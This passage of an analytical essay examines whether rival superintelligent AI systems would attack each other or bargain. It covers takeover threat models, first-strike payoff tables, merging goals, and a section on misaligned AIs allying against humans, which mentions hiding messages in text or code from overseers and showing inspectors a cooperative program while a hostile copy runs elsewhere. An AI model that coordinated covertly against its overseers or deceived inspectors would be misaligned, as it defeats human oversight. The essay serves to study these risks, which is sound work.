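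The waiting game has limited relevance to a fast takeoff, as its inventor acknowledges. If the chance of takeover doubled every week, it would rise from 1 per cent to certainty in less than seven weeks. If the number of rivals grew 1.5 times a year, it would barely increase in that time, and the overall chance of success would reach about 95 per cent. Only rivals that already existed would be a serious problem. Starting with three equal systems instead of one would divide the overall chance at every date by three, but it wouldn't change the best date to attack.

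The formula also assumes that only one system can achieve its goal. A system that needed only part of the Earth, or was willing to share, wouldn't have to treat each new system as an enemy it must destroy. It might then prefer waiting a long time in safety to making a desperate attack. The writer guesses that taking over the world is very hard and that rivals would multiply faster than any system's chances of success improved. If so, there would be early attacks, but people would have a good chance of surviving them.

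### Whether attack is easier in cyberspace

Both models need an estimate of how hard it is to attack another AI system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take theirs from cybersecurity, where they think attack has the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender fixes the flaw it found, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker found the same one, so the attacker almost certainly gets in.

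The advantage shifts towards the defender as both sides search harder. If the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender fixes 90, the attacker still gets in about two times out of three. If the defender fixes 99, the attacker's chance falls to 10 per cent, and if it fixes all 100, the chance is zero. A superintelligence that could find nearly every flaw in its own software might therefore be very hard to hack, as long as it had time to fix them before the attack.

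*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the balance between AI attack and AI defence in cyberspace as unknown, and notes that it matters most between powerful actors because their resources are similar. Experiments and field data have since provided some evidence on this balance.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each had one agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents broke into the opponent's machine in 28.3 per cent.

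Fixing one flaw is an easy standard, however. The defenders fixed a flaw and kept their machine's services fully available in only 23.9 per cent of cases, and in 15.2 per cent they also kept every intruder out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 per cent, but with only 46 results for each role, Balassone and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference. The defenders started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. Claude Sonnet 4 is also now far behind the best current models.

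Better evidence comes from real software. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4 per cent.

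The fall in the share of flaws exploited is a smaller gain for defence than it sounds, because the number exploited didn't change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share falls by 60 per cent. The data show that publishing many more flaws didn't help attackers, which was a real worry, but not that attacks became rarer. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the fixes.

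More importantly for a war between AI systems, the defenders in this study had the better AI, whereas the attacker has it in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Project Glasswing is closer to the head start in defence that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend, in which developers repair a system's weaknesses before it has to defend itself. A leader could likewise use its lead to make itself safe instead of attacking.

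Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses a mathematical model that treats the known flaws in a company's network as a queue. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and the company can fix 60, then after ten weeks 400 known flaws are still open to attack. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers whose numbers multiply for as long as a flaw stays open. In one scenario, the defenders have enough capacity to fix flaws but find them too slowly, and the attackers overtake the defenders. A defending system therefore has to speed up both finding and fixing flaws, while an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed.

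British officials have become more worried over the past few months. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, as Martin reported. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same situation in early November. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

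Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The weaknesses involved were not new. AI had made it cheaper and faster to exploit organisations that neglected basic precautions, but this doesn't show that it can beat a well-defended target.

On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, although the institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

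Much of this evidence concerns companies that are slow to install updates, and a superintelligence defending its own servers might not be slow. It could rewrite its software, watch every connection and disconnect from the internet if necessary. A long attack also gives the defender many chances to notice it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. If a defender had a 2 per cent chance of detecting each step, an attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed only about half the time.

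Shifting the balance towards defence may not always help, although an advantage for attack is usually thought to lead to arms races and first strikes. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage, but they did worst at an intermediate balance, not when attack had the greatest advantage. If the same holds for AI systems, and attack starts out much easier than defence, a small improvement in defence could leave both sides worse off, and only a large one would make them safer.

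## Why rivals might make a deal instead of fighting

Even a first strike that would probably succeed may be a mistake if the attacker could get nearly as much by negotiating. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out negotiation. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that many explanations of wars between states do too. War destroys things both sides want, so a full explanation must show why rational leaders don't avoid the damage by agreeing in advance on something close to the result they expect from fighting.

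Suppose two systems are in dispute over resources worth 100. The leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 to the leader (70 minus 10) and 20 to its rival (30 minus 10). Any split that gives the leader between 60 and 80 is better for both. Fearon's general rule, with costs and shares as fractions of the prize, is that both sides prefer a deal to war if:

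leader's chance − leader's cost < leader's share < leader's chance + rival's cost

The range of possible deals is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a war with small losses leaves little room for a deal. If those losses were only 1 for each side, the leader's share would have to fall between 69 and 71, and a small misjudgement could keep the two systems from agreeing. A quick and tidy purge like the one A. Nobody imagines would be this kind of war.

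Fearon's result also requires that the two sides can divide the prize, and that neither prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. An AI system might not meet these conditions. If its goal needs at least 90 per cent of the Earth's resources, a guaranteed 70 per cent is useless to it, so it may prefer a war that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Fearon points out that a lottery can get round this problem, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two AI systems could draw lots, with a 70 per cent chance for the leader, and get the same odds as in a war without the damage. But the loser would still be able to fight, and would have good reason to. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a suitable deal exists even when the two sides can't divide the prize, and that the real difficulty is making the loser keep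 it.

### When the balance of power is about to change

Suppose the disputed resources are worth 100 and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The leader's chance of winning is 70 per cent now and will rise to 95 per cent by next month. War will then be worth 85 to the leader, so it won't accept a deal for less, and its rival can hope for at most 15. The rival would get 20 on average by fighting today, so it should attack now, even though it will probably lose.

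The leader would much rather avoid this war, and it could promise its rival 25 forever. But the rival knows that next month the leader will be strong enough to take back at least 10 of that. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising side is dominant. Powell argues that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the side that gains from it is certain to want to break its promise.

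In this example, if the leader's chance of winning a war is set to rise by more than 20 percentage points, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, war is the rival's best choice whatever the leader promises. If the rise is smaller, peace is possible, but the rival has to hope that the leader won't demand as much as it can next month. The leader could reduce the danger by slowing its own progress, if the rival had some way to check that it had done so. It could also make a concession it can't take back, such as letting the rival send a fleet of machines into space before the balance of power shifts.

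*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts between states that are both large and rapid "exceedingly rare". A fast takeoff could produce one in weeks. In the earlier example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the chances of winning simply follow the ratio of capabilities, a system with a one-month lead then goes from a 70 to a 95 per cent chance in about three weeks. If both systems doubled at the same steady pace, however, the ratio would stay the same, and so would the leader's chance of winning. Fast progress therefore creates a commitment problem only if it keeps speeding up or the leader pulls away for some other reason.

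The leader has the same problem in reverse when its advantage is greatest. If the rival is about to catch up, the leader's chance of winning will fall from 95 to 50 per cent. Fighting at its peak is worth 85 to the leader, but once the two are equal it can get at most 60. So both have a reason to attack early, the rival before the leader surges ahead and the leader before the rival catches up.

Governments could also be in the rival's position. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that the belief that an AI takeover is imminent could itself be an existential risk, because one of several nuclear-armed militaries might start a war to prevent the takeover.

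A deal can also shift the balance of power by itself. Powell applies the same reasoning to disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Chip factories also affect later bargaining. A system that gives up a tenth of its chips to keep the peace is weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more, so it might fight rather than give up the first tenth.

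### What each side hides

Two systems can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. If the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the rival thinks its own chance is 50 per cent, the leader will want at least 80 and the rival at least 40. These demands add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that perfectly rational opponents with the same information would agree on the odds, so any disagreement must come from something only one side knows, such as the strength of a secret weapon. Each side could share what it knows, but both have an incentive to exaggerate their strength. In the original example, a rival that believed the leader had a 90 per cent chance would expect to gain nothing from fighting, so the leader could demand almost everything. The rival therefore has good reason to doubt the leader's claims.

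Even an honest leader may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. If its advantage is a software flaw the rival hasn't found, revealing the flaw lets the rival fix it. Superintelligent systems would presumably make fewer mistakes than human generals in working out the odds from shared evidence, but they might have more to hide. For example, a satellite can't photograph a copy of an AI system on somebody else's server the way it can photograph a tank division.

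### The reward for surprise

The pseudonymous writer who proposed the waiting game also made a payoff table for two AI systems that each plan to defeat humanity and then the other. Each can attack the other first or wait and grow. The numbers are each system's percentage chance of final success, with the first system's before the colon.

| | Second system attacks first | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
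| First system attacks first | 20 : 20 | 51 : 10 |
| First system waits | 10 : 51 | 50 : 50 |

If the second system waits, the first gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If the second attacks, the first gets 20 by attacking too and only 10 by waiting. Attacking is better in both cases, so two rational systems attack and get 20 each, even though each would get 50 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

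The result depends on a surprise attack having a one-point advantage over mutual waiting. If a surprise attack were worth 49 instead of 51, neither system would gain by attacking one that waited, so mutual waiting would be stable. Mutual attack would also be stable, because a system that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The outcome would then depend on whether each system trusted the other to wait. With a surprise attack worth 45, a system should wait if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait. With a surprise attack worth 30, the threshold is one-third.

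The writer made up the numbers to illustrate a problem, and nothing in the essay shows that surprise would be worth 51 rather than 45. A small penalty would also remove the temptation to strike first. If each system left a deposit worth 2 points with a third party and lost it by striking first, attacking a system that waits would bring only 49. The writer considers punishment by a third party but objects that only another AI system would be strong enough to enforce it, and that this system would want to destroy both others. But if the enforcer's goals allowed sharing, it could charge a fee instead.

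Powell's theory covers surprise attacks as well as slow decline. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that if a side could strike first but doesn't, the advantage passes to its opponent, which is a large and rapid shift in power. In the table, a system's chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent if it waits and is attacked.

Another proposed deal is an "AI mafia", an alliance whose members share knowledge and destroy any system that refuses to join. But a slow-growing member would fall further behind every day and have a strong reason to attack the fast-growing ones early. Members may also have different goals in the war on humanity. A system that aims to keep people permanently drugged and happy has to stop one that plans to kill them, and it might join the alliance only to betray it.

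### Promises that a rival can read

States can't show each other their intentions, but AI systems are made of code, which some writers expect to solve the commitment problem. If the rival could read the leader's code and see that the leader would keep a promise of 25 even after its chance of winning had risen to 95 per cent, the rival would have no reason to attack.

Game theorists have worked on a simple version of this since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and betray it otherwise. If both players submit this program, they will cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But the method is fragile, because the program would betray another that behaved the same way but had one variable renamed.

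Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes attempts to do better. Researchers built programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will cooperate in return, but these worked only in a logical language designed for the purpose. In a 2013 tournament that allowed ordinary programs, attempts to analyse opponents failed so badly that the top three entries ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 by having each program sometimes cooperate without simulating the other. If the chance of this is 5 per cent at every level, the chain ends after about 20 levels on average.

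A more ambitious idea is for the two systems to merge their goals. Suppose one wants red paperclips and the other wants blue ones, and the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, both could adopt a compromise goal and stop being rivals. Some writers call this a values handshake.

The two systems would have to negotiate the form of the merged goal as well as the weights. A simple weighted sum would not work as a compromise. A system that maximised 0.7 × red clips + 0.3 × blue clips would make only red ones, because every kilogram of metal adds more to the total as red clips than as blue. For the system to make both, each extra clip must add less value as its colour becomes more plentiful. Maximising 0.7 × log(red) + 0.3 × log(blue), for example, puts 70 per cent of the metal into red clips and 30 per cent into blue.

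They could also build a new system with the combined goal and give it all their resources. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay, proposes this as a natural point of agreement for superintelligent systems that have learned to specify their own values exactly. The new system would keep the peace and divide the gains. According to a footnote, each founder might try to sabotage the project in its own favour, but cryptography might let them approve the new system only if it has the values they agreed on. Nobody has shown how to do this. In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 merge without such a guarantee because neither can win alone.

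### Whether the rival can trust what it reads

Reading a rival's program is useful only if that program is the one that will run. A system could show its rival a cooperative program and keep a hostile copy elsewhere, and even a perfect inspection of the first wouldn't reveal the second. A system that improves itself every week would also need a new inspection every week. Inspection is also dangerous for the system being inspected, because the rival might find flaws that it could use in an attack.

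The programs in these tournaments were also much simpler than any modern AI system, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to prove formally how an adversary's general program will behave. A superintelligence would be much better at such proofs, but its opponent would be equally good at writing programs that resist them.

AI models are already fairly good at reading short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, written as computer code, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent when every name was a meaningless string.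 Most of these programs weren't written to fool a reader. Even so, a model with 88 per cent accuracy would read all ten of ten rivals correctly only 28 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before each later round, each side could read the other's previous program and rewrite its own. They told some copies to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and others simply to score as many points as possible. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition based on these scores, a population of cooperators was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game about collecting coins, the copies told only to maximise their score drove out both.

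Being able to read code therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. The players in these games could also replace their programs after every round, so a program committed its player for only one round. The leader in the commitment problem is in roughly the same position, since they can make a sincere promise and still revise it a month later.

Glass's own tournament avoided the difficulty of reading code by using nine strategies written as short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, read the other's document and either split a sum equally or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6, as referee, decided what each document implied. Every strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. The one that always shared came second to last. The one that always took came last, because only the unconditional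 sharer gave it anything.

This result is weaker evidence for deals between AI systems than it seems. Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so with a sum of 60, receiving half from another player is worth about five times as much as the dictator loses by sharing. For a system that valued every unit equally, the gain and the loss would be the same size, so sharing would be beneficial much less reliably. The referee also ensures that every strategy does what its document says. Each player is certain to face dictators itself, whereas a system that destroys its rival may never again depend on anybody's generosity.

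### An alliance that leaves humans out

If superintelligent systems can overcome these difficulties, they might make peace with one another and still be hostile to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, whose arguments *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* sets out in a more organised form. He imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expected them to cooperate with each other but not with people. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't join any agreement that depended on such reasoning.

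*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* accepts this but argues that such an alliance doesn't require anything so exotic. It describes a hypothetical tribe caught between two colonial powers that hate each other. The tribe secretly offers to help one of them trap the other. Before its next meeting with the tribe, that power meets its enemy many times to discuss borders and trade. During these talks, the first power hints at the tribe's offer to win a point, the enemy begins to suspect a trap, and the offer loses value. Eventually the enemy makes a better offer, and the two powers divide the land. They feel no loyalty to each other, but they negotiate with each other far more often than with the tribe, so each new version of the deal suits them better.

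AI systems could have a similar advantage over humans. If two systems exchanged a proposal every second and met their human overseers once an hour, they would complete 3,600 rounds between meetings. According to the essay, they could also hide messages in ordinary text or in slightly odd programming choices. They might not even need to communicate. If the best ways of reasoning are much the same for everybody, each superintelligence could work out what the others would decide and expect them to cooperate if it did.

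That last step is doubtful, because two systems can reason in exactly the same way and still choose differently when their situations differ. In the example where the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 70 to 95 per cent, if both systems reason perfectly, the rival will fight now and the leader will try to delay.

A reader of the essay instead predicted that some AI systems would be partly aligned with humans and would form a coalition around what they had in common. The misaligned systems would then have to form their own coalition, much like the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would probably have turned on each other if they had won. Which coalition forms depends on how many systems care about people at all, and the essay assumes that none do.

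The colonial comparison also suggests that an alliance against a weaker party may not bring a wider peace. European powers agreed on rules for dividing Africa at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, and were at war with each other thirty years later. AI systems might likewise cooperate until humans no longer mattered and then fight over what was left. But if superintelligent systems can bind themselves to share out humanity's resources, it is hard to see why they couldn't do the same with the rest. Anyone who predicts both an alliance against humans and a later war between the systems has to explain the difference.

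### How present models behave in a crisis

Researchers have begun to put language models in charge of simulated conflicts. In wargames between invented nations, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated, some got into arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then, at the same time, chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

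At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those the simulation's random accidents had escalated a smaller action. In 329 turns, the models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or giving in. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

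The models' signals were poor evidence of what they would do. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at medium levels it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. In one of these, its opponent cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

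Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about opportunities that might soon be gone. This looks like Powell's commitment problem, but the instructions for those games told the models that the opportunity might not come again, so they may only have been following that cue. The games also had to produce a winner, which makes a compromise look like a defeat. A concession was an ordinary move that didn't oblige the opponent to give anything in return.

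Models look much more cautious when they advise a government on a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied which country had to decide, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended threatening to use them more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time.

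Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole contrast. The format probably matters more. Payne's models played many turns against an opponent that could exploit restraint, while those in the benchmark had no opponent and nothing to win. The contrast suggests that a model's caution as an adviser is weak evidence of how it would behave as a competitor.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A promise from such a system would be unreliable even if it were sincere, because another copy might later decide differently.

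The most encouraging result for bargaining came from a small side test in which Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option to a sample of questions. The eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. This kind of deal should exist under Fearon's theory, but the main experiment could not detect it because it offered only full cooperation or none. In that experiment, Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time.

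None of this is much evidence about superintelligence. The models were acting as human governments or advising them, and they had learned about nuclear strategy from human writing, much of it from the Cold War. They had no resources of their own to lose, and stronger models have since replaced several of them. In the crisis games, they also couldn't read each other's code, merge their goals or build a common successor. If superintelligent systems are better than states at keeping the peace, those abilities would probably be the reason.

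## How fast new technology can be designed and tested

A deal between rival systems is most likely to fail when one of them is about to become much stronger, and a first strike works only if the leader finishes it before its rival has a defence. Whether the deal fails and whether the strike works both depend partly on how quickly a system can turn an idea into a working weapon. Premise 5 is that superintelligent systems could do this very quickly, but a new weapon usually takes many rounds of trial and error.

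### The design-test cycle

A design-test cycle is one round of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. Suppose a cycle takes 100 days: 45 to design a prototype, 25 to build it, 15 to test it and 15 to interpret the results. Designing and interpreting are thinking, so thinking takes 60 days and physical work takes 40. A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes the thinking in under an hour and a half, but the physical work still takes 40 days, so the whole cycle is only about 2.5 times as fast.

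The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. In the example, f is 0.6, so even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make the cycle more than 2.5 times as fast. But if the system also cut the physical work from 40 days to 10, the cycle would take just over 10 days, making it about ten times as fast.

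The speedup depends heavily on how much of a project's time goes to thinking. If thinking took up 99 per cent of the time, as it might for some software, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed would make the project about 91 times as fast. If thinking took up 20 per cent, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied similar arithmetic to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for cells or animals to grow, which nothing can shorten. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes about a year. If robots also make the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, including the three-month wait.

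Both multipliers come from the better results reported for particular tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed the multipliers to eight senior biomedical researchers. Seven of the eight thought 25 times was too high for running experiments, and all seven who gave an answer thought 100 times was too high for designing them. Their doubts about design count for less here, because a superintelligence is by definition much better at design than they are. A rogue system secretly building a weapon would also skip some of the delays these researchers face, such as ethics approval, which takes 50 to 138 days on average, and the wait between a paper's first public draft and its publication in a journal, which is typically 199 days.

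Better thinking can also reduce the number of cycles. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories in which an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. The median algorithm needed a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with, but in most studies that method was choosing experiments at random, which a competent scientist would also beat.

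Suppose a new weapon takes human engineers 12 cycles, and a superintelligence needs only a sixth as many.

| Cycles needed | 100 days each | 40 days each | 10 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 days | 480 days | 120 days |
| 2 | 200 days | 80 days | 20 days |

A leader with a seven-month lead could finish in time in four of these six cases. If the lead is one month and the rival needs five days to build a defence, the leader has 35 days, so it needs cycles that are both few and short. The leader would still have to make the weapon in useful numbers after that.

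Running more copies of the system helps only if they can work on different things at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might later rebuild the factory much faster. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

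### Whether thinking can replace testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they argue that the delay would be much smaller than it seems. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because the shopping still takes an hour.

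An intelligent system would try to shorten that last hour, however. It might find the answer in old data or think of a quicker test. It might run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. It could build equipment that runs experiments faster. It could also skip a test by designing a device that would work whatever the result.

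Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. The project is a good example of people removing a bottleneck, but it still took 13 years, and the fast final stage relied on tools from the slow early ones. Sequencing DNA also involves much the same measurement billions of times. A weapons project could speed up in the same way where it needs many similar measurements, but less so where each prototype fails for a new reason.

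Space probes are a better comparison. Engineers can't test a probe's design by launching it repeatedly, so they spend a long time checking and correcting it before launch, and they fit instruments that let them run new experiments from Earth. A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast could do years of this checking in days. The same approach would work well for weapons made from familiar parts, such as a better drone. But engineers can trust a probe's design because they have tested its components on the ground and understand how objects move in space. They would not have the same grounds for trusting the design of a weapon that relied on a poorly understood material or reaction.

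Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, after a wait that Yudkowsky and Soares put at eight years. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The wait was eight years only if it began in 1911, when he published an early prediction of how far the Sun would bend starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. He corrected it by thinking, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but anyone who had relied on it in the meantime would have been wrong.

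Relativity is also an unusually favourable case, because a few equations describe gravity almost everywhere. A weapon, by contrast, has to work in dust and bad weather, against an opponent trying to make it fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Preparing for both answers works well when only one question is open. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and no device could allow for each one separately, though a robust design might make many of them irrelevant.

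An attacker also needs more certainty than a scientist who can try again. If a weapon has ten untested parts and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 60 per cent. Skipping tests therefore saves time but makes the weapon more likely to fail.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

Debate about how fast new technology can be designed and tested has focused mostly on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule with microscopic machines. Eric Drexler set out detailed designs for such machines in 1991. If the machines could copy themselves, an AI system would no longer need human factories. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that gets unwitting people to make the first machines for it, then uses later generations of the machines to kill everyone at the same moment.

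In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal examined how close anyone has come to building such nanobots. In the early 2000s, a research group began a project to build a molecular factory out of diamond-like materials. They hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030. Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. In one simulation, even the better of two tools pulled the atoms away again four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, the same tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

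The project had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, nobody could have told whether the atoms were in the right place. The team then switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

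titotal guesses that molecular factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. AI could speed up some of the calculations and microscope work. But somebody would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed, and building a fully automated laboratory would itself be a huge project. Enthusiasts have also been far too optimistic before. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that the technology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

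Several readers replied that the difficulties of a small, underfunded group of humans are weak evidence about a superintelligence. They have a point, since the 60-year estimate is for human researchers at their present pace. Better judgement might also have saved the ten months, because Moriarty had warned before joining that even the most basic step was nearly impossible in practice. But better judgement wouldn't have produced an image of the surface, and a superintelligence that chose a more promising material would still have to learn how that material behaves.

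*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that even a superintelligence could not design working nanobots on the first try. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it, but there is no comparable catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. A superintelligence could learn more than humans from each experiment, but someone would still have to run the experiments. The essay concludes that the system would need top human laboratories for at least several years, which would give people a chance to refuse to help. According to the essay, humanoid robots or more flexible factories could change this over the following decades.

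One of titotal's readers pointed out that nanotechnology matters mainly to the scenario in which everybody dies without warning. If a system can't quickly make machines that replace human industry, it has to build and defend factories, which people and rival systems can see. AI systems could fight a war without nanotechnology, but an attacker would find it much harder to prepare in secret.

### Why chemistry is hard to simulate

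A system could avoid laboratory experiments if it could calculate what the atoms would do. Physicists know the equations, but solving them exactly takes far too much computation for all but the smallest molecules. The electrons all affect one another, so the computation required can grow exponentially with their number. If each extra electron doubled the work, 50 more would multiply it by about a million billion, which is more than any realistic increase in computing power could offset.

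Chemists therefore use approximations. With one of the most accurate common methods, the amount of calculation grows with the seventh power of the size of the system, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten million times as much calculation. With a faster method, density functional theory, it grows with the cube, so the same increase takes only about 1,000 times as much. But this method's errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine whether a reaction happens. The diamond researchers had this kind of problem when two approximate simulations gave opposite results and only an experiment could show which was right.

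However, designers don't always need an exact answer. One reader of the essay on nanobots quoted Drexler as observing that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel. Engineers pull a sample until it breaks, then use that measurement to design any number of bridges. A superintelligence could likewise choose parts that are easy to predict and make them stronger than necessary. This greatly reduces the number of tests but doesn't eliminate them.

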